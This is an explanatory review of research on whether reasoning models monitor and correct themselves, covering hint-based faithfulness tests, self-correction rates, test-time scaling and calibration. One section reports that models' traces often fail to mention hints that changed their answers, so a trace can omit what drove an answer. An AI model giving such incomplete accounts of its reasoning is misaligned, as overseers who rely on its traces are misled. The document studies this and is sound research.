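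*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested ten models. When a Gemma model could write its own sentences, it moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale, but outside models of similar skill could move scores about as far by writing the sentences for it. When the sentence was fixed, seven models showed no control. The other three models' scores differed by at most 2 points between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it.

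It may be easier for a model to report its internal states than to control them. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directly changing models' activations also changed their reports, and treats this as preliminary evidence of monitoring. But changing how a model represents a sentence would also change how it classifies that sentence, even without self-monitoring.

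The failures of control matter less for reasoning models than they might seem to, because an uncertain model can write another check in its trace, which changes its later activations. The Gemma model's 24 points came indirectly, through this kind of written check.

### Do traces mention what shaped the answer?

A trace is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors one option. When the model switches to that option, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and R1 only 39%.

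Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, with hints that always favored a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the traces acknowledged them in 70% of those cases, with rates for individual models from 40% to 90%. Traces acknowledged 79% of the hints that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access, but 36% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same option before. Longer traces were not consistently more faithful. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote a median of 3,818 tokens and acknowledged 57% of the hints that changed its answers, while GPT-OSS 120B wrote 951 and acknowledged 85%.

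R1 scored 75% in this test, almost twice the earlier figure. The hints were more explicit, but the score also depends on which model judges the traces. In *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a follow-up by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, two Claude models judged the same R1 traces. The older model's result was close to Anthropic's published figure, while the newer one rated the traces as much more faithful, so small differences between such percentages mean little.

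The Redwood follow-up covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. All of them still followed some hints, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged doing so. But the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning for most of the newer closed models, and the summaries may have omitted some acknowledgments.

Hint tests are only indirect evidence about self-monitoring, because a trace could omit a hint and still mark every doubtful step. But they show that a trace can leave out something that changed the answer, so a trace that expresses no doubt is weak evidence that the network contains no sign that something is wrong.

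### Internal signals and written ones

There is fairly good evidence for internal monitoring signals, at least in the open models that researchers can probe. A model's activations predict whether its answer is right, and an activation pattern linked to confidence can affect whether the model continues. The written trace reflects these signals only loosely. This is a bigger problem for people reading the trace than for the model, which could still use a signal of doubt that doesn't appear in the text.

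## Do the checks in a trace correct mistakes?

Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The model benefits from this information only if it changes its wrong answers and keeps its right ones. A check can fail at either, so we need to count the right answers it makes wrong as well as the mistakes it corrects.

### Repairs and spoiled answers

Suppose a share *a* of a model's first answers are right. Checking then repairs a share *d* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The final accuracy is

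*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

If *a* = 0.70, *d* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.02, the model first gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Checking then corrects 30 of the 300 wrong answers but changes 14 of the 700 right answers to wrong ones, so the final accuracy is 0.716.

Checking helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, so the more accurate a model's first answers are, the larger *d* must be relative to *f*. At a first-try accuracy of 0.70, *d* has to be more than 2.3 times *f*. At 0.95, it has to be more than 19 times *f*, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. With the same *d* and *f* as before, a model with 0.95 accuracy would repair 5 answers in 1,000 and spoil 19.

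The two rates are also better evidence about monitoring than the change in accuracy is. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the small Qwen model to reconsider, it became more accurate in mathematics, but their counts imply that it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and made about 23% of its right answers wrong. Its accuracy rose only because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If it had started at 95% accuracy with the same rates, it would have lost about 20 percentage points.

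### What reflection adds after a first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) measured what reasoning models gain from the text they write after first stating an answer. The study used 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems. A language model found every line that stated a candidate answer, and a program marked each candidate right or wrong. Everything after the first candidate counted as reflection.

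Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because most first answers were right and a good checker would confirm those. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, improved from 89.1% to 90.6% accuracy on average, gaining 1.5 of a possible 10.9 points. It must therefore have corrected at least 14% of its wrong first answers, and more if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. The same calculation gives minimums of 7% to 19% across the eight models.

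These averages hide a large difference between easy and hard problems. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, reflection raised R1-0528's accuracy by only 0.4 points. On MATH-500, an easier set, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 98.4%, so the model appeared to correct two-thirds of its mistakes. Some of those corrections may be measurement errors, because a misread first answer followed by a correctly read final one would look like a correction. People who checked a sample of the extracted answers judged about 6% to be faulty. R1-0528 also rechecked more on MATH-500, where its first answers were more often right, stating 6.3 candidate answers per trace compared with 3.7 and 3.0 on the two AIME sets.

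Still, reflection did some good. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which is about a quarter more mistakes. Someone who needs the right answer might accept the extra tokens, even though most of them don't change the answer.

### What models learn from reflection

Reflection corrects little, yet models trained on long, reflective traces do well. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took traces in which R1 or Qwen3-8B had stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write a conclusion for each version. This produced six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the most reflective set covered only about half as many problems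 as the least reflective. They then trained two ordinary models, one Llama and one Qwen, on each set.

Models trained on the most reflective set of Qwen3-8B traces were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With R1's traces, reflection accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces contain several ways of solving the same problem, and that training on them therefore makes a model better at solving new problems.

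These traces contained few corrections to imitate, since even the versions cut at the first candidate answer ended in the right answer. A further experiment therefore varied the share of training traces that contained a correction, from none to all. A larger share did not make the trained models better at correcting themselves. After a wrong candidate answer, the next candidate was right only about 4% to 6% of the time at every share tested.

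Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two open models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### Checks before the first answer

This method may miss the most useful checks, which happen before the first candidate answer. A student who checks each line of algebra as she writes it will seldom need to change her final answer, and Kang and colleagues would count all her checking as part of the first try. R1-0528 wrote about 7,200 tokens on average before its first candidate answer, which leaves plenty of room for such checks. Better checking at this stage could also explain part of the gains from reinforcement learning.

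Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, provide some support for this reply. They found mistakes that Qwen3-8B had made early in its traces and inserted a prompt signaling that something was wrong. When the prompt came during the model's first solution, the model corrected the mistake 67% of the time. When it came during later solutions, the model made what they call fake corrections 64% of the time, changing the wording but keeping the faulty logic, and made no correction 31% of the time. Part of the drop may be because the model had by then built much more text on the mistake. Since the prompt signaled that something was wrong, the experiment shows that the model could correct an early mistake, but not that it would have noticed the mistake on its own.

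Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, counted self-corrections anywhere in the trace. They had a small Qwen reasoning model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared its traces on the same problem. Traces with a self-correction reached the right answer 27 percentage points more often than those without one. For the version of the model without reasoning training, the difference was 8 points. In a wider comparison of small open models on MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 41% of traces that contained a reasoning flaw, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On a test of logical reasoning, ordinary models recovered from such flaws more often, in 25% of flawed traces compared with 11% for reasoning models.

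This seems to contradict d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who found lower accuracy in traces where the model changed its approach. But revising a step is different from abandoning a strategy. The labeling may also have made self-correction look more effective than it was, because GPT-4o could see the correct answer and may have been more likely to label a revision as a correction when it succeeded.

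The reply is therefore at least partly right. Models do seem to catch some mistakes before they reach a first answer, though Kang and colleagues' figures give little indication of how many. The figures do show that, on hard problems, further checking after the first answer rarely corrects a mistake.

### Repeating a mistake after explaining it

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes checking easier. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. Models had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people think past an obvious answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting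 wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy a question already in the test.

Eight models each attempted four questions in each of eight sessions. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any judge rejected it on any criterion. After a failure, the model that had made the attempt explained why its question had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again.

The average pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441. Only failed questions got a second attempt, so the model could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This made *f* zero by design, and the score could only stay the same or rise. Models that tried again without advice did about as well as those that used two of the three kinds of written advice, so much of the improvement seems to come from having a second chance.

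Among failures that the judges could categorize, the same type recurred in 80.8% of cases. In one example, o4-mini reasoned that a riddle about lily pads wasn't part of the test, although it is. After its question failed because the riddle was on the test, the model made the same argument and submitted the riddle again. But a few types of failure were so common that many repeats would occur by chance. Of the retries that failed, 85% repeated the original type, compared with about 75% expected by chance.

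The five reasoning models in the study (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and DeepSeek's reasoning model) improved by an average of 0.22, the same as the other three models. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and eight sessions per model is a small sample. The judging was also uncertain. Two graduate students who marked a fifth of the questions had an agreement score of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the language models agreed with the students' final marks about as well as the students agreed with each other. A model that monitors itself well may still fail because it can't invent a good trick question.

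### Asking for a second look

Doubts about self-correction predate reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers without telling them which were wrong. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. As in the test-question experiment, this method left no chance for a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

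Results for more recent models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models, including some reasoning models, revise their answers on up to three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. On grade-school word problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output corrected 48% of its wrong answers and made only 4% of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points.

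Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, shows what happens at higher accuracy. It got 1,220 of the 1,319 word problems right at first. It then repaired 27 of its 99 mistakes and spoiled 31 of its right answers, so it ended up slightly worse. A repair rate of 27% and a spoiling rate of 2.5% would have been a clear success for a weaker model. (Token limits cut off about half of its first traces, so it might do better with more room.)

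Stronger models may also have harder mistakes left to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of a DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek model corrected fewer of its errors. If this pattern is general, *d* will fall as *a* rises. But *d* doesn't fall in Kang and colleagues' figures, where R1-0528 repaired a larger share of its mistakes than much weaker models trained on R1's output.

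### Correction through training and outside feedback

Developers can train a model to correct itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it was asked to review its answers. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can lead it to improve its first attempt and then repeat it unchanged. The researchers therefore first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, and later added a bonus for improving between the two.

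After this training, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from just under 10%. The share of all problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell by more, from 15.8% to 1.4%. Reluctance to change answers would have reduced corrections too, but they rose, so the model had become better at telling which answers to change. This is monitoring by the functional standard, though a weak form, because the model still failed to correct most of its mistakes.

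Outside feedback makes correction easier by identifying what is wrong. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool that tested whether the web links in their citations worked. Only 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final responses were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano also called the tool, but it failed at control even though the tool did the monitoring. It kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Some of its invented links survived as many as 14 rounds of correction.

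### Newer models

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them from 2026, on 400 picture puzzles in Chinese and English. In one, the letters M and A sit inside a large E, which gives "M-A-in-E", or Maine. When a trace showed both a first preferred answer and a final one, the researchers compared the two.

All eleven models' final answers were more accurate than their first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points, though several of the gains were small enough to be chance. Qwen 3.8 Max had one of the clearest improvements. It corrected 23 of its 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of its 101 right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. At those rates, checking would stop improving accuracy if about 79% of first answers were right, although the rates would probably be different on easier puzzles. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude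 Opus 4.8 ran with their thinking mode off, so their results are weak evidence about long reasoning.

Guo and colleagues also examined traces in which a model explicitly identified a conflict, such as a clue that didn't fit its answer. Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of these traces contained no effective revision afterward. Some models also found a better interpretation and then dropped it. Doubao 2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, dropped 653 of the 1,084 better interpretations it found.

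The model's earlier reasoning seems to be part of why it keeps wrong answers. The researchers took 44 cases in which Qwen 3.8 Max had detected a conflict while holding a wrong answer. They deleted its previous reasoning but left the puzzle and a note of the evidence and the conflict. The model then kept its wrong answer in 9% of cases, compared with 48% when the old reasoning was left in. But it found the right answer in only 16%, up from 11%. In the remaining three-quarters, it gave up its wrong answer without finding the right one.

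## When does longer thinking make answers more accurate?

Models that think longer have often scored much higher, even though reflection after a first answer corrects few mistakes. Much of the gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps from room in a longer trace for more steps that build on earlier ones, or for several solutions to the same problem. Extra thinking can also lower accuracy, sometimes on questions that a model answers correctly without thinking.

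### From seconds to hours

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included a chart of AIME accuracy against test-time computation. Accuracy rose steadily, but the computation axis was logarithmic, so steady gains required multiplying the computation. If every doubling added 5 points, the first doubling would take one extra unit of computation and the fifth would take 16.

DeepSeek's curves for R1-Zero show accuracy and trace length both rising during training, while the model was changing. Marjanović and colleagues point out that DeepSeek didn't test whether a finished model does better when it thinks longer. R1-Zero could have become better at mathematics and wordier for partly separate reasons.

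In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 worked examples, then lengthened its reasoning traces with a method called budget forcing. Whenever s1 was about to end its trace, their software blocked the end marker and added "Wait", so the model continued. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems on the 30-problem test. Accuracy leveled off after about six extensions, and blocking the end marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The software added "Wait" whether or not the answer was right, so the model's own monitoring played no part in deciding when to continue.

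Thinking times soon grew much longer. In 2025, The Decoder quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that o1 thought for seconds and the company's new mathematics olympiad model for hours. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described new results on ten research problems. The tokens used to find the solutions cost an average of about $200 per problem.

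Models don't always make this effort unprompted. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, told Scientific American that most of the prompt for one successful OpenAI proof was there to make the model work hard enough. The people who wrote that prompt had already judged that the problem deserved a long attempt.

For Claude Fable 5.2, a late-2026 model, most of the gain from raising the effort setting is reached by the middle level. Longer traces may not explain all of that gain, since the setting also changes how the model uses tools.

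### Ten attempts at one problem

Parallel scaling is easier to analyze than a longer trace because the attempts don't affect one another. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. Ten independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one will be right 89% of the time. For *k* attempts with a success chance of *p*, the probability of at least one right answer is

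1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Researchers call this coverage. The formula overestimates it if the attempts aren't independent or if *p* is an average over very different problems. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but ten attempts will solve no more problems than one.

Coverage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. Voting does this well when the wrong answers are scattered. If 20% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, the right one will nearly always win a vote among 100 attempts. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in 30% of its attempts, the vote will be right only about 7% of the time, compared with 20% for a single attempt, and adding more attempts will lower that further. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers. Proofs are hard to match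 because two sound proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common.

A verifier judges each attempt separately, so a mistake is no more likely to be accepted because it is common. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns one accepted answer at random. If each of ten attempts has a 20% chance of being right, the system will return a right answer about 66% of the time. A perfect verifier would raise this to 89%, the chance that at least one attempt is right.

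Harder problems need better verifiers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only 8% of the answers that the imperfect verifier accepts will be right, because wrong attempts far outnumber right ones. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier would have to reject all but about 1 in 1,000 wrong answers.

Reasoning training may improve selection more than coverage. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which reasoning models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. On this account, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce, on its first attempt, a solution it could already produce occasionally. But Hu and colleagues also cite trained models that found solutions absent from the base model's attempts. The base models may also have caught up partly by luck, because a model with hundreds of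 attempts will guess some answers correctly when they are short numbers.

A single long trace can also contain several attempts, and the model then has to choose among them. Marjanović and colleagues compare R1's repeated reconsiderations to sampling several answers in sequence. In one trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people around a table with Pierre, Rosa and Thomas together. It first treated the three as a block and got 720, which is right. It then fixed Pierre's seat and put the other two on either side of him, which missed the arrangements where Pierre sits at the end of the group, and got 240. By the twentieth round of reasoning it had a third answer, 480, so its further thinking had added two wrong answers to the right one it found early.

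### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

The strongest evidence that long thinking can help is OpenAI's release on October 6, 2026 of 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. The papers contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it received, a remarkable rate for open problems, and made at least some progress on about 9%.

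OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. At least one result, a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, probably took far more. OpenAI said it did not come from the company's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean a much longer effort.

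The release doesn't show how much of the success was due to length. Three hours is an average, and measuring how accuracy changes with length would require results for the same problems with less computation. A better-trained model might also have solved some of them quickly.

Proof checking helped establish which results were right. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step follows. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The day after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that paper's construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws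 three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended theorem. Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. It says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code accompanying a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary, so readers have to rely on the written argument for the full conjecture.

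OpenAI was still adding Lean versions after the release, so a person or system had evidently chosen many of the papers without a finished formal proof. It is difficult to pick out correct proofs this way. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted proof attempts for all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had posed as a test for AI. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes at least five attempts as very likely to be correct. The company had also believed its attempt on problem 2 was correct until experts' comments changed its mind. With a proof checker, the same model could fail many more times because a bad proof would be much less likely to reach a reader.

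### Errors that accumulate

The sign error in October also shows why long arguments are fragile. If each step of a solution has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is less than 1%.

Reasoning models reach correct answers after much longer traces than that, so these assumptions can't all hold for them. A model that noticed and fixed half of its errors would get through 100 steps 61% of the time, and one that fixed nine in ten would succeed 90% of the time. Many steps also belong to abandoned attempts or repeated checks, where an error matters only if it changes the answer.

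Models can also lose track of what they wrote earlier. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems and then restate the fact. In 30% of the 50 trials, R1 never chose one. In the rest, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time, and when it failed, it sometimes produced gibberish. That recall rate is adequate for many purposes but may be too low for a proof that depends on several earlier results at once.

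Extra checking carries a different risk. If a model keeps checking, and each check repairs a share *d* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of its right ones, its accuracy will approach

*d* / (*d* + *f*)

wherever it starts. With *d* at 10% and *f* at 2%, this limit is 83%. After ten checks, a model that began at 70% accuracy would have climbed to about 80%, while one that began at 95% would have fallen to about 87%.

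Real checks are unlikely to keep the same rates throughout a trace. Jiang and colleagues found far fewer corrections when they flagged a mistake during later solutions than during the first. If *d* falls as a trace grows, the gains will fade sooner than the formula predicts, and accuracy could peak and then decline.

### R1's rumination

R1's traces contain a lot of checking that adds nothing. Marjanović and colleagues divided each trace into an opening attempt, usually the longest part, and a series of "reconstruction cycles" in which the model reconsiders it. Some cycles, especially early ones, try a new approach. Many return to an idea R1 has already examined, which the researchers call rumination.

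In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 had to work out how many bolts of fiber a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 quickly reached the answer, 3 bolts. It then checked whether "half that much" meant half of the blue fiber, concluded that it did, and checked twice more. The researchers argue that someone monitoring their own progress wouldn't keep rechecking something they had just settled with confidence.

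One measure of rumination was how often a trace repeated the same five-word sequences. Repetition was higher on harder problems, and there was some evidence that it was also higher in traces that led to wrong answers. But a longer text has more earlier phrases to repeat, and R1 writes more on hard problems, so some of the apparent rumination may be a side effect of length.

The same study tested how accuracy varied with trace length by having R1 attempt each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME 50 times and sorting the traces for each problem into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, as did the average over all 30. In multiplication, R1 was always right for numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong for numbers of more than twelve. Accuracy rose and then fell with trace length only for numbers between those sizes. On the AIME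 and two easier sets of mathematics problems, right answers also had shorter traces on average than wrong ones.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest two causes. R1 may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, so the trace is long because the attempt was already failing. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and end with another, in which case the extra thinking causes the error.

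Comparing the accuracy of short and long traces can be misleading. In an invented example, 60 of 100 attempts at a problem go smoothly and stop early with the right answer. The other 40 run into contradictions and continue, and 15 of them eventually succeed. Short traces are then right 100% of the time and long ones about 38% of the time, but stopping every trace early would have produced 60 right answers instead of 75.

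Comparing traces on the same problem controls for difficulty but not for luck between attempts. Comparisons across problems are even less reliable, because harder problems usually produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Still, trace length doesn't track difficulty closely. Hu and colleagues cite work in which length often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data.

To measure the effect of length itself, Marjanović and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning traces at various limits on school word problems and made it answer. Without a limit, R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens. Removing nearly half of its output didn't reduce accuracy much, so for most of these problems the later thinking was wasteful but harmless. They also warn against reading their results as evidence against test-time scaling, because a model that fails on a problem with a short trace may still solve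 it with a longer one.

### Inverse scaling

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more thinking makes models worse. They used two designs. In the forced-length design, they prompted models to do a particular amount of thinking, using a token budget and phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings instead. In the natural-length design, they didn't mention length in the prompt. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy by rank.

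Their simplest task was counting. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with longer thinking in both designs. With five distractors in the prompt, R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its thinking got longer at natural length, but it showed no such pattern when the researchers set the length.

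When its length wasn't controlled, R1 may have written more because a distractor had already misled it, just as failing attempts at AIME problems run long. The drop in Opus 4's accuracy is better evidence that longer thinking can itself cause errors, because the decline also appeared when the experimenters varied the length. But this design is still imperfect, since telling a model to "ultrathink" about two pieces of fruit may suggest that the question contains a trick.

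The traces give some idea of what went wrong. Models got caught up in the irrelevant numbers, considered the simple answer and then returned to the numbers. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible for most exam questions. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the forced-length design. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more thinking in that test, although its overall accuracy was lower.

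The second task, predicting students' grades from their habits, had no trick. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 thought longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Its errors grew, as did those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini. Other models gave noisy results, and Qwen3-32B improved.

Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this problem. All the models made smaller errors, and Opus 4 kept focusing on study hours however long its reasoning trace was. The models looked through the examples for students similar to the one in question. Longer thinking had given Opus 4 more opportunity to develop unsupported theories, which it could now test against the examples.

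The third task used 200 logic puzzles in which a model must use a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives where. At natural length, longer traces were less accurate for all the models that Gema and colleagues discuss in detail. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tried every possible arrangement and doubted sound deductions. Results at forced length were more mixed. As traces grew, R1 still got worse, but o3 improved on the largest puzzles, which had no distracting clues, and Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered.

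Gema and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models overthink more when they choose the length themselves. But it could equally arise because failing attempts run longer, since a trace's difficulties can determine its rank by length only in the natural-length design. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to stop the long natural traces early and check whether they had the right answer at that point.

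On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, the models stayed accurate as they thought longer. One of these sets, GSM-IC, includes irrelevant sentences, so distraction alone doesn't always make longer thinking less accurate. Gema and colleagues designed the new tasks to find failures, so the results show that longer thinking can hurt accuracy, but the tasks aren't a fair sample of what people ask models to do.

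### What predicts a gain or a loss

Extra thinking is most likely to help when a problem needs more steps than fit in a short trace and the model can do most of those steps correctly. R1's multiplication results fit this pattern. Its accuracy on small numbers had no room to improve, and it failed on very large numbers however long it wrote. Extra tokens helped only on mid-sized numbers, and only up to a certain length.

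The benefit of longer thinking also depends on whether reasoning can supply what the model lacks. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that test-time scaling doesn't reliably improve factual accuracy. A model that never learned a person's birth date can't derive it, although it may write several plausible dates. For some calculations and searches, a tool would help more than a longer trace.

Longer thinking is most likely to lower accuracy when the first answer is already good and the prompt contains material that could lead the model to change it. The counting task met both conditions. Opus 4's accuracy began near 100%, so it could only stay the same or fall, and the distractors could lead the model to revise its answer. On the standard arithmetic sets, models seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one, so longer reasoning used more tokens without reducing accuracy.

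Longer thinking is less risky when the model can check its answers against something, such as the handful of examples in the grades task or a proof checker in research mathematics. Because a proof checker catches failed attempts, a developer can let the model think longer even if most attempts fail. Without such a check, the model has to recognize its own best answer, and extra attempts may make that harder, as they did with the seating problem.

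Gema and colleagues tested models that were current in 2025, and it is unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still lose accuracy when they think longer. The newer evidence is indirect. In Guo and colleagues' picture-puzzle study, which used mostly newer models, final answers were more accurate than first answers. Claude Fable 5.2 improved unevenly at the highest effort levels, which suggests that extra effort still does little on some tasks but doesn't establish that it lowers accuracy.

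Models that can skip reasoning on easy prompts, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, may avoid losing accuracy on counting questions like the one about an apple and an orange. To test this directly, researchers could run these models and GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons, on the counting questions at every effort setting, and compare how each model's answers to the same question change as effort rises.

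## Does longer thinking help a model know when it is wrong?

A model will get some answers wrong however long it thinks, and its user has to decide which ones to check. The model could help by expressing less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Longer thinking often brings reasoning models' stated confidence closer to their accuracy. The evidence that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones is weaker, and some experiments suggest it makes them worse at this.

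### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But it has no discrimination, because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Its confidence therefore can't help anyone find the mistakes.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's size. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, with a stated confidence of 95% on 60 of them and 65% on the other 40. If 45 of the 60 (75%) and 24 of the 40 (60%) are right, the gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, and the weighted average is 14 points, or 0.14.

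AUROC, the score researchers use for probes, also measures discrimination. It is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always says "80%" scores 0.5, and the one in the last example scores 0.58. A model that said 99% whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong would score a perfect 1. If it were right half the time, its calibration error would be nearly 0.5, but a user who had learned what "98%" meant could catch every mistake. Anyone with a record of a model's past answers can correct its calibration in this way. Poor discrimination is harder to fix from outside the model, so discrimination is the better test of self-monitoring.

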